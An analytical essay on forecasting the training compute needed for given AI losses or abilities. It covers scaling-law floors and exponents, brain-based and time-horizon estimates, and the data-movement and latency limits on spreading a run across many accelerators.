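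OpenAI has shown that an extrapolation of that size can work. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but its formula included a floor below which the loss cannot fall. In the data that Ferbach and colleagues read off the graph, which span about ten powers of ten in compute, a law without a floor explains 96% of the variation, while a law with a floor explains 99.99%. This seems to be the best evidence that the curve bends, and it counts against the form of the law that Lu used in 2025.

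### Why the floor is so hard to find

Researchers can learn very little about the height of the floor from training runs of feasible size. Ferbach and colleagues showed this by fitting the single power law to their FineWeb results several times, with a different upper limit on the floor each time. The exponent was 0.048 when they kept the floor near zero and 0.074 when they let it rise to 1.05.

Their largest models had a loss of about 2.5 nats. Cutting that by 10% would take 9 times the compute with the low floor and 13 times with the high floor, a small difference for planning a training run. Cutting it by 32% would take about 3,200 times the compute with the low floor, about 49,000 times with the high floor, and well over 100,000 times under the law with two slopes.

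A higher floor gives a higher exponent, which on its own would reduce the computing power needed. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. But the higher exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, and a 32% cut in the whole loss is a much larger cut in that part. In the FineWeb example, this larger cut affects the forecast much more than the higher exponent does, so adding a floor makes the forecast less optimistic. Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise the Chinchilla formula itself, because it has little theoretical support and a small neural network fitted the losses in their experiments considerably better.

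More careful fitting helps only up to a point. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula by the usual method to four published sets of training runs, including the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest run in each set, the equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

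Part of that disagreement arose because the usual method had not found the best constants. So Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one, and tested it on artificial data. Two fits that were both within 1% of the best still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. Lu's target is 3,090 times beyond a starting run that is already far beyond most published experiments, so a factor of 100 in either direction is probably a modest allowance for error. Gundlach and colleagues also list the choice of floor among the main sources of uncertainty in their own extrapolations from small models.

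A shortage of text would raise the lowest achievable loss further. *Practical Scaling Laws* finds that for any fixed amount of data, the best achievable loss stays above the floor even with unlimited compute. Beyond a certain size, larger models do worse with the same data. The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 therefore applies only if the supply of fresh text never runs out.

### Lu's 2026 revision

Lu adopted a floor in the 2026 paper, which defines progress as a fall in excess loss:

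$$\frac{L(t) - E}{L(0) - E} = \left(1 + \frac{t}{1\text{ year}}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

If efficiency never improves, the compute needed to reach a target loss is proportional to $(L_{\text{target}} - E)^{-1/\kappa}$, which grows without limit as the target approaches the floor $E$.

The paper also corrects a mistake about where the exponent comes from. In the Chinchilla law, the best number of parameters grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the exponents on parameters and data. The parameter term of the loss, $A/N^{\alpha}$, therefore falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The best amount of data grows as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so the data term falls at exactly the same rate, and the exponent for the excess loss as a whole is

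$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

In 2025 Lu gave the exponent relating loss to compute as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is instead the exponent for how the data should grow with compute. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, that formula gives 0.54, so a 32% cut in loss would take only about twice the compute. The mistake did not affect the headline figures, because Lu took the exponent for those, 0.048, directly from work on language models.

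With the same constants, the corrected formula gives about 0.154. Lu's 2026 paper uses 0.063 instead, in a graph of excess loss over time, and does not explain the choice. It is close to the 0.065 that Ferbach and colleagues found on FineWeb when they allowed a floor and left the vocabulary's operations out of the compute. The difference between 0.063 and 0.154 is enormous in practice:

| Exponent for excess loss | Compute multiple for a 32% cut in excess loss | Compute multiple to halve excess loss |
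|---|---|---|
| 0.063, Lu's 2026 value | 460 | 60,000 |
| 0.154, Hoffmann and colleagues | 12 | 90 |
| 0.178, Besiroglu and colleagues | 9 | 49 |

There may be very little excess loss left to remove by adding compute, even though the two lower rows make that approach look promising. Under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, Lu's cluster would finish its first year with an excess of about 0.07 nats. Using 90 times as much compute would remove half of that excess, or about 2% of the total loss.

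The 2026 paper doesn't recalculate the 3,000-year figure, and doing so would require a value for the floor. If the loss still has to fall from 1.0 to 0.68 and the exponent is 0.063, the multiple is about 460 with no floor, 16,000 with a floor of 0.3, and 11 million with a floor of 0.5.

Lu's general argument still holds after the revision and is arguably stronger, because a floor makes the last reductions in loss take even more compute. But the figures of 3,000 years and 300 million GPUs no longer work as estimates. They were calculated correctly from a law without a floor, which Lu no longer uses to measure progress.

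### Ord's paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the same kind of arithmetic to ask why anyone finds scaling laws encouraging. He started from the results of Kaplan and colleagues, in which halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. Their graph of loss against compute looks like steady progress only because both axes are logarithmic.

Ord then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.050, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often treat a problem as manageable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than 3. Ord adds that better algorithms have not changed this pattern. On the estimate Ord uses, they divide the compute needed for a given result by about 3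 each year, but each further improvement still requires the same proportional increase in compute as before.

Ord argues that the Chinchilla law requires even more compute than a power law would, because its curve bends away from a straight line. This is consistent with Chinchilla's higher exponent, under which halving the excess loss takes only 90 times the compute, because Ord is measuring the whole loss. When researchers fit a law without a floor to the Chinchilla runs, they get an exponent of about 0.05, close to what others have found.

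The weak point in this argument is its measure of quality. Customers don't pay for lower loss itself, and one divided by the loss is only one of many ways to turn loss into a score. Ord accepts this but replies that although measures of AI quality improve very slowly as resources grow, the effects on the real world may grow much faster. If a model's revenue rises steeply enough with its quality, each training run could fund the next, larger one, until power, chips or data ran short. The eventual result might be a system that could do more than half of all human work, which could justify a cost thousands of times that of any earlier project.

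Usefulness can rise faster than loss falls. Suppose a task has only one acceptable answer, 1,000 tokens long, and a model's loss on those tokens averages 0.005 nats. The model's chance of writing the whole answer correctly is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If that loss falls by 32%, the chance rises to $e^{-3.4}$, or 3.3%, which is almost five times as high. Most real tasks have many acceptable answers, so the effect would usually be weaker.

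Five times the success rate is still a poor return on 3,090 times the compute. For value to keep pace with compute under Lu's exponent, a 10% cut in loss would have to make a model 9 times as valuable, and a 32% cut 3,090 times as valuable. A project can be worthwhile without meeting that standard, as long as its total value exceeds its total cost. Ord's reply depends on this condition, but Ord presents it as a possibility and doesn't estimate how value depends on loss.

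The history of GPT models gives the reply some support. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.048, a 70-fold increase cuts the loss by only 18%, yet users noticed a clear improvement each time. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about 5,000-fold, more than the 3,090-fold increase in Lu's calculation. Lu's target looks so remote because the starting point already requires 100,000 GPUs running for a year.

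## Targets stated as abilities instead of loss

Most people care less about a model's loss than about when it could write a sound scientific paper, finish a month-long software project or do most office work. Several forecasters have tried to estimate the training compute needed for such abilities, and each estimate relies on an extra assumption about how the ability relates to loss, compute or the workings of the brain. The estimates range from millions to quadrillions of accelerator-years.

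### Text that passes for human writing

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method called the Direct Approach. They assume that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. Suppose a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games are shorter than that, so the program would pass for a grandmaster in nearly any single game.

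For text, the judge reads one token at a time, starting from even odds that a human or the model wrote it. Some tokens are more likely to come from a human and others from the model, and a judge who knew both sets of probabilities could update the odds after each token. On human text, the average update to the logarithm of the odds equals the model's excess loss, provided that the floor in the scaling law is the true unpredictability of human writing. If the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, the average number of tokens needed is

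$$T \approx \frac{s \ln 10}{L - E}$$

Here $L - E$ is the excess loss, and the slowdown factor $s$ is how many times more text a real judge needs than a perfect one. To get a compute requirement, the forecaster chooses a length $T$, solves for the excess loss, and then calculates the compute $C$ from the Chinchilla law, in which the excess loss is about $1070/C^{0.154}$ nats.

Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this method and chose scientific papers as the target because AI that could produce them would probably transform the economy. The two missing inputs came from an internal poll, which gave a length of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale) and a median slowdown factor of 53. In the forecasting model, the midpoint length and median slowdown require an excess loss of about 0.006 nats, which takes $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP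 to reach.

Epoch AI regards such a figure as a soft upper bound, since a model can be competent without imitating anyone. For example, a Go program can play brilliantly in a style no human would use. Epoch AI's forecast therefore moves every estimate closer to $10^{25}$ FLOP, cutting the distance in powers of ten by two-sevenths. That brings $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ down to about $4 \times 10^{31}$. The size of the cut is a judgement rather than a measured value.

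Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024) used the same equation but estimated the slowdown from data. In the online game "Human or Not?", players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading roughly 30 to 50 tokens, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. A perfect judge of GPT-4 would have gained about 0.14 nats per token, so Liu put the slowdown between 5 and 14 and used 10. This is a rough estimate too, because the game ran on several models and its players were not trained judges.

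With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4's writing should pass as human for about 150 words. A 4,000-word scientific paper is 27 times as long, and under the Chinchilla law, a model that could pass for that length would need about 2 billion times the compute, or $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the larger model would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

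That conclusion depends heavily on the constants. In the Chinchilla law, excess loss falls so slowly with compute that doubling the length of text takes about 90 times the compute. The table shows the method's results with different inputs, including the corrected version of the Chinchilla law, which Besiroglu also worked on.

| Length of text | Slowdown | FLOP, original law | FLOP, corrected law |
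|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 tokens, the middle of Epoch AI's range | 53 | $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ | $6 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 5,600 tokens, Epoch AI's figure for an average paper | 53 | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 4,800 tokens, Liu's 4,000-word paper | 10 | $4 \times 10^{34}$ | $2 \times 10^{32}$ |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of a million, and all of them are for text about as long as one to four scientific papers. Under the corrected law, Liu's figure of 200 years of world output falls to slightly less than one year. Changing the slowdown alone can make an even larger difference. In Epoch AI's poll, the slowdown ranged from 10 to 290, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end, and the compute differs by a factor of about 3 billion between the two ends of that range.

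The method also needs a much more precise estimate of the floor than we have. The target excess loss is 0.006 nats or less in two of the three cases, while the corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats. If human writing is 0.03 nats per token more predictable than the fitted floor, a judge with Liu's slowdown would distinguish any model of this kind from a human within about 770 tokens, however much compute went into the model.

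### Estimates based on the brain

Before anyone tried this, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, had estimated the compute for "transformative" AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra's main method starts from the human brain, which Cotra estimates to perform the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Because AI designs in 2020 seemed less refined than the brain, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. A neural network that ran on $10^{16}$ FLOP per second would typically have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training compute is then

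$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times n$$

where $F$ is the FLOP the model performs per second of its own thinking, $n$ is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters, and $H$ is the effective horizon length. This last quantity is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a company might take months per example.

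Cotra combined three versions of this estimate with three simpler ones:

| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | $10^{27}$ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback after about 30 seconds | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, feedback after about 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
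| Brain-like network, feedback after about a year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% went to the possibility that even the evolutionary figure was too low. Cotra later raised the lifetime median to $10^{28}$, reasoning that if much smaller runs were enough, some company would already have done one.

Cotra names the horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. Going from 30 seconds to a year multiplies the compute estimate by about ten million, and there was little evidence for either choice. Training on quick feedback might teach skills that carry over to long projects, in which case the short horizon would be enough for those too.

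Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used $10^{36}$ FLOP as the median requirement for AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks. Davidson states this figure for 2020 algorithms, but *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from the same model, labels it as the requirement with 2022 algorithms. The two-year difference matters little because the estimate is uncertain by many powers of ten. A run of $10^{36}$ FLOP would take 80 trillion accelerator-years.

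Davidson used the same distribution of requirements as Cotra, so this figure doesn't independently support Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, also took its requirement from the same method. All three models therefore rely on the same guesses about the brain.

Davidson added a second target, AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson guessed that this would take $10^{32}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the full requirement, but thought any fraction from a tenth to a hundred-millionth was plausible. The estimate rested partly on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much compute. Two more improvements of that size seemed about enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a factor of about 100,000.

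Another argument used brain size. Data on people suggested that a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", a brain ten times as large would add about 120. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the compute, so this argument implies a much smaller compute gap between doing some tasks and doing all of them. It also assumes that an AI's strengths would be spread as evenly across tasks as a person's. Language models have been far more uneven, and such a model could do many jobs long before it could do them all.

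To compare these figures with today's training runs, we have to adjust for six years of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, cites an estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, algorithms in late 2026 are about 700 times as efficient as those of 2020. A run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, the extrapolated record for late 2026, would be equivalent to about $4 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is several hundred times Cotra's revised lifetime figure, and AI has not yet had effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the lifetime figure was probably too low. The other estimates are all above $4 \times 10^{30}$, and Davidson's target for 20% of tasks is about 25 times that.

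Astral Codex Ten goes further and treats the 30-second version as ruled out, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. But this confuses the length of a task with the delay before feedback in training. Under Cotra's short-horizon version, fast feedback is enough to train a transformative model, and a model trained that way could still handle long tasks. The retrospective is more convincing when it argues that requiring years looks too strict, since people can usually break long projects into shorter pieces. It also finds that keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the overall forecast.

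### Time horizon as a target

A brain-based estimate can't be tested until someone builds the AI it describes. The time horizon, by contrast, already has measured values for many models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* relates it to compute with a simple model:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

$Y$ is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. $C$ is training compute, and $A$ is a multiplier for better algorithms. If $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when compute rises by 1%, then

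$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma \times (\text{growth of } C + \text{growth of } A)$$

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a fairly steady rate. Since experiments drive algorithmic progress in this model, steady growth in compute produces steady growth in $A$. If all three growth rates were constant, $\gamma$ must have been constant. That makes $F$ a power law, and with algorithms held fixed the time horizon grows as $C^{\gamma}$.

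The paper checks this by comparing models that share the same methods but differ in compute, using two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For Llama, the researchers measured time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted 30 data points with a single shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation ($R^2 = 0.906$).

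The largest models did slightly worse than a straight line would suggest, possibly because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same text, which left the largest ones with too little for their size. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law, $R^2$ rose to 0.949, with a slope of 0.454. The paper calls this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, since there are only two model families and the line may still bend at the top.

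With a slope of 0.454, a tenfold longer time horizon needs $10^{1/0.454}$, or about 160, times the compute. With a slope of 0.5, it needs 100 times. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an online forum post, plots time horizon against training compute for many models and finds a slope of 0.694, which implies only 28 times the compute. But newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so this slope includes gains that came from algorithms. As the post notes, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. Among just four GPT models, the slope falls to 0.509, which implies 92 times the compute, though these models also differ in their algorithms.

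Suppose a model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 used, has a time horizon of eight hours. The table shows how much compute longer time horizons would take. The hours are working time, so 160 hours is about a month of full-time work and 2,000 hours is about a year.

| Target time horizon | Compute multiple, slope 0.454 | Compute multiple, slope 0.694 | Accelerator-years, slope 0.454 |
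|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 160 | 28 | 6.4 million |
| 160 hours | 730 | 75 | 29 million |
| 2,000 hours | 190,000 | 2,900 | 7.6 billion |

For a year-long task, the choice of slope changes the estimate by a factor of almost 70. The 0.454 slope is the right one for a projection without improvement, because it comes from models that use the same algorithms. It may still be optimistic, because when the researchers let the slope fall as compute grew, the fit improved further, to an $R^2$ of 0.972, and longer tasks became harder to reach.

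The compute estimate also depends on how time is counted. A commenter on the forum post noted that a 24-hour task is three full working days, or most of a week once other duties are counted. If a forecaster took "one month" to mean all 730 hours of a calendar month instead of 160 working hours, the estimate would be about 28 times as large.

### What a lower loss does to task length

The slope also gives a rough way to judge Lu's target, a 32% cut in loss that requires 3,090 times as much compute. That increase would make the time horizon about 38 times as long, so a model that could handle a day's work could handle nearly two months' work. Combined with Lu's exponent of 0.048, the slope implies that a 10% lower loss goes with tasks about 2.7 times as long.

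The Direct Approach implies that ability grows far more slowly with compute. Under the original Chinchilla law, passing as human over text ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute, whereas a tenfold longer time horizon takes 160 times. The two targets are different. To pass as human, a model has to match people's word choices, habits and mistakes closely enough that no judge notices a pattern. To finish a software task, it only has to produce something that works, so it can use whichever solution is easiest for it.

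In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues give a reason why task length can rise so quickly. If a task consists of many steps, each done correctly with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins it, then a model has an even chance of finishing a task of

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that is about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the tasks ten times as long, so a benchmark of single steps could appear to have stopped improving while the length of tasks was still growing rapidly.

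The formula leaves out recovery from mistakes. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually finds it when the program fails, and models that test their own work can do the same. Recovery could let a model finish much longer tasks at the same accuracy per step. But mistakes may also become more likely as a task goes on and earlier errors accumulate. The argument is a reason to think small gains might matter, but it can't be turned into a compute figure until someone measures how the error rate falls with compute. If the formula were exactly right, the slope of 0.454 would mean that multiplying compute by 160 cuts the error rate per step tenfold.

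The compute needed also depends heavily on how reliable the model must be, and most work requires better than an even chance of success. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, a model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time completes tasks of about two and a half hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about seven minutes 99% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, raising its success rate on eight-hour tasks to 80% would take about 12 times as much compute, and raising it to 99% would take about 11,000 times as much.

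Time horizons may also overstate what a model can do in an ordinary job. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Much real work has neither, and an employee must also find out what the client wants, remember what was agreed last month and produce work that colleagues can maintain. Astral Codex Ten says that METR's graph does not translate perfectly into real life. If real projects were, say, ten times as hard for a model as METR tasks of the same length, every compute estimate for them would rise by a factor of about 160. The slope might still hold, since the correction would only shift the starting point.

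Training compute also isn't the only thing that lengthens a time horizon. Another commenter on the forum post observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, lie above a line drawn through the earlier GPT models. Astral Codex Ten likewise finds a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began to let models use more compute while answering. A slope measured on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 describes the older approach. Nobody has published a comparable slope for current reasoning models, and it could be steeper or shallower.

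### Delays if compute slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses its model to project what would happen if OpenAI's compute grew more slowly. It takes OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

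Allowing the slope to fall as compute grows makes the delays much longer. A one-week time horizon then arrives seven years late instead of two. This suggests the forecast is quite sensitive to the choice of curve, since the straight and curved lines both fit the 30 data points well.

These forecasts assume that chips and algorithms keep improving. If both stopped improving, a developer that doubled its training compute every year would double its models' time horizon every 2.2 years, at a slope of 0.454. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

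### Abilities that AI reached in 2026

Mathematics is a severe test of the estimates for scientific work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in his account of the proofs, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

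The companies haven't published how much compute these results took. Even if each of the 10,000 agents had used ten H100s for the whole 88 hours, a generous allowance, the search would have taken about 1,000 accelerator-years, or $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Training the model probably took far more, perhaps as much as the extrapolated record of $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Liu's target of $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP would take every AI chip sold by the end of 2026, about 50 million H100-equivalents, about 64,000 years.

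Better algorithms explain only part of this gap. Liu's figure is about 8 million times the extrapolated record, or about 40,000 times under the corrected Chinchilla law. Four years of algorithmic progress, with efficiency tripling each year, would account for a factor of about 80. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning may have added more than that rate captures, but the simplest explanation is that the target was much too strict. A reader might recognise a machine's style within a page, while a proof checker tests only whether each step follows. Barnett and Besiroglu had allowed for this by calling their estimate an upper bound. Liu's narrower prediction has held up better, since the models that found these proofs are more than scaled-up GPTs.

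The proofs are weaker evidence about Cotra's and Davidson's targets. A model can practise mathematics on a huge scale because software can check its answers, and few other jobs provide such clear feedback. A model that solves a famous problem may also still fail at many routine tasks. Still, in 2020 most people would have ranked these results among the most difficult for AI to achieve, and AI achieved them with much less compute than the estimates for generally capable AI. It seems unwise to assume that AI will gain abilities in order of how difficult people find them.

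The table converts the main targets into the number of H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation. The time-horizon rows start from the hypothetical eight-hour model, and the last column shows which methods each estimate holds fixed.

| Target | FLOP | Accelerator-years | Methods held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 10 times as long | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | 6.4 million | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 slope |
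| Tasks 20 times as long | $3.7 \times 10^{29}$ | 29 million | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 slope |
| Loss 32% lower (Lu) | $3.9 \times 10^{30}$ | 310 million | Lu's 2025 baseline |
| Transformative AI, 30-second feedback (Cotra) | $10^{31}$ | 800 million | 2020 |
| Paper-like text, after the downward adjustment (Epoch AI) | $4 \times 10^{31}$ | 3 billion | Chinchilla law |
| Tasks 250 times as long | $10^{32}$ | 7.6 billion | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 slope |
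| 20% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | $10^{32}$ | 8 billion | 2020 |
| Paper-like text, before the adjustment (Epoch AI) | $1.6 \times 10^{34}$ | 1.3 trillion | Chinchilla law |
| Transformative AI, 9-hour feedback (Cotra) | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2.4 trillion | 2020 |
| A 4,000-word paper that passes as human (Liu) | $4 \times 10^{34}$ | 3.2 trillion | Chinchilla law |
| All cognitive tasks (Davidson) | $10^{36}$ | 80 trillion | 2020, or 2022 on the model's site |
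| Transformative AI, one-year feedback (Cotra) | $10^{38}$ | 8 quadrillion | 2020 |

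## More accelerators or longer training

Lu's two plans, 300 million GPUs for one year and 100,000 GPUs for 3,000 years, use the same compute but would face different obstacles. Adding chips speeds up a run only as far as developers can divide the work among them, and some of the work has to happen in sequence. The longer run avoids that difficulty, but someone would have to keep it going for 3,000 years to get the result.

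### How developers divide a run among chips

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch. The software then updates the parameters. The next step can't start until this update is finished because it uses the new parameters, so extra chips can only help within a step.

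Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways of dividing a step and argue that there are no others:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups must combine their gradients before every update.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different chips, and the text passes along them as on an assembly line. Chips can sit idle while the line fills and empties, so developers feed the batch through in many small pieces.
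- Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer, which make up most of the arithmetic in training. The chips must exchange results after almost every multiplication.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models and puts different experts on different chips.

Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model trained on 4,096 GPUs. Its developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each layer's arithmetic 8 ways (64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096). The batch held about 4 million tokens, or roughly 1,000 per GPU. If Lu's 309 million GPUs shared a batch of that size, there would be about 75 GPUs per token.

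### The critical batch size

The obvious remedy is a bigger batch, but its benefits run out. A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. A larger sample makes it more accurate, but once the direction is clear, sampling more text adds little. McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula in 2018 for how much a single step lowers the loss, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also use:

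$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{crit}}/B}$$

$B$ is the batch size, $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the improvement per step from an infinitely large batch, and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size. Far below the critical size, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress of each step, so twice as many chips finish training in about half the time. A step achieves half of the maximum improvement at the critical size and 91% at ten times that size. A developer who made this tenfold increase with ten times the chips would therefore train only 1.8 times as fast and use 5.5 times the compute to reach the same loss.

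The critical size grows as training goes on. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly and then trained a model with a billion parameters on batches that started small and grew. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original version, in 43% fewer steps. The critical size is also larger for longer runs, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that this comes mostly from the amount of text and not from the size of the model. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a formula from an earlier study of a model with 302 million parameters:

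$$B_{\text{crit}} = 22.9 \times D^{0.47}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens.

Lu's target needs about $3.9 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb based on the Chinchilla law, that would train a dense model with about 180 trillion parameters on 3.6 quadrillion tokens, if so much text existed. For that much text, the formula gives a critical batch of about 470 million tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph more cautiously expect batch size and the number of layers to grow at about the same rate. Since only the ratio matters in their formulas, they use a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers for models of any size. Whether Lu's one-year plan would work depends largely on which of these two assumptions is used.

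### Communication and latency

As developers cut the work into smaller pieces, the arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the data that chips have to move for it. Halving the sides of two square matrices, for example, cuts the arithmetic of multiplying them to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run among GPUs. They count utilisation as substantially reduced when it drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. With H100s, this happens at about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for dense models and $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. Beyond that scale, adding chips still speeds up the run, but each one contributes less.

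Latency sets a harder limit. It is the delay that remains however small the piece of work, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results. Each layer in their model has two multiplications, and the calculation passes through the layers forwards and then backwards, so a step takes at least

$$4 \times \text{layers} \times \text{latency}$$

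With 100 layers, each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Multiplying this by the number of steps, which is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, gives the shortest possible run. This limits a three-month run to about $2 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP, regardless of the number of chips. A broader Epoch AI study from 2024 gives a range from $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP.

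Lu's short plan allows a year for training instead of three months. In the simplified formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the size at which utilisation starts to fall and the latency ceiling both grow with the square of the run's length, because twice the time allows a model twice the size, which takes four times the compute. A year therefore raises them 16-fold, to about $3 \times 10^{29}$ and $3 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. Lu's run is well below the latency ceiling and could in theory finish in about five weeks. But it is about 12 times the size at which a one-year run starts to lose utilisation. Above that size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so the plan might need two or three times Lu's 309 million GPUs. The same run would be within the efficient range if it took about three and a half years on about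 90 million GPUs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, mainly because they depend on the square of the batch size. Epoch AI recalculated the three-month threshold with a critical batch size that grows as $D^{0.47}$ and got about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, slightly less than Lu's run needs. With a batch of 470 million tokens, the shortest possible time for Lu's run would fall from five weeks to about eight hours. The formula behind that batch size comes from a model roughly 600,000 times smaller than the one Lu's target needs. It is therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that limits on parallel training would make the one-year plan wasteful rather than impossible.

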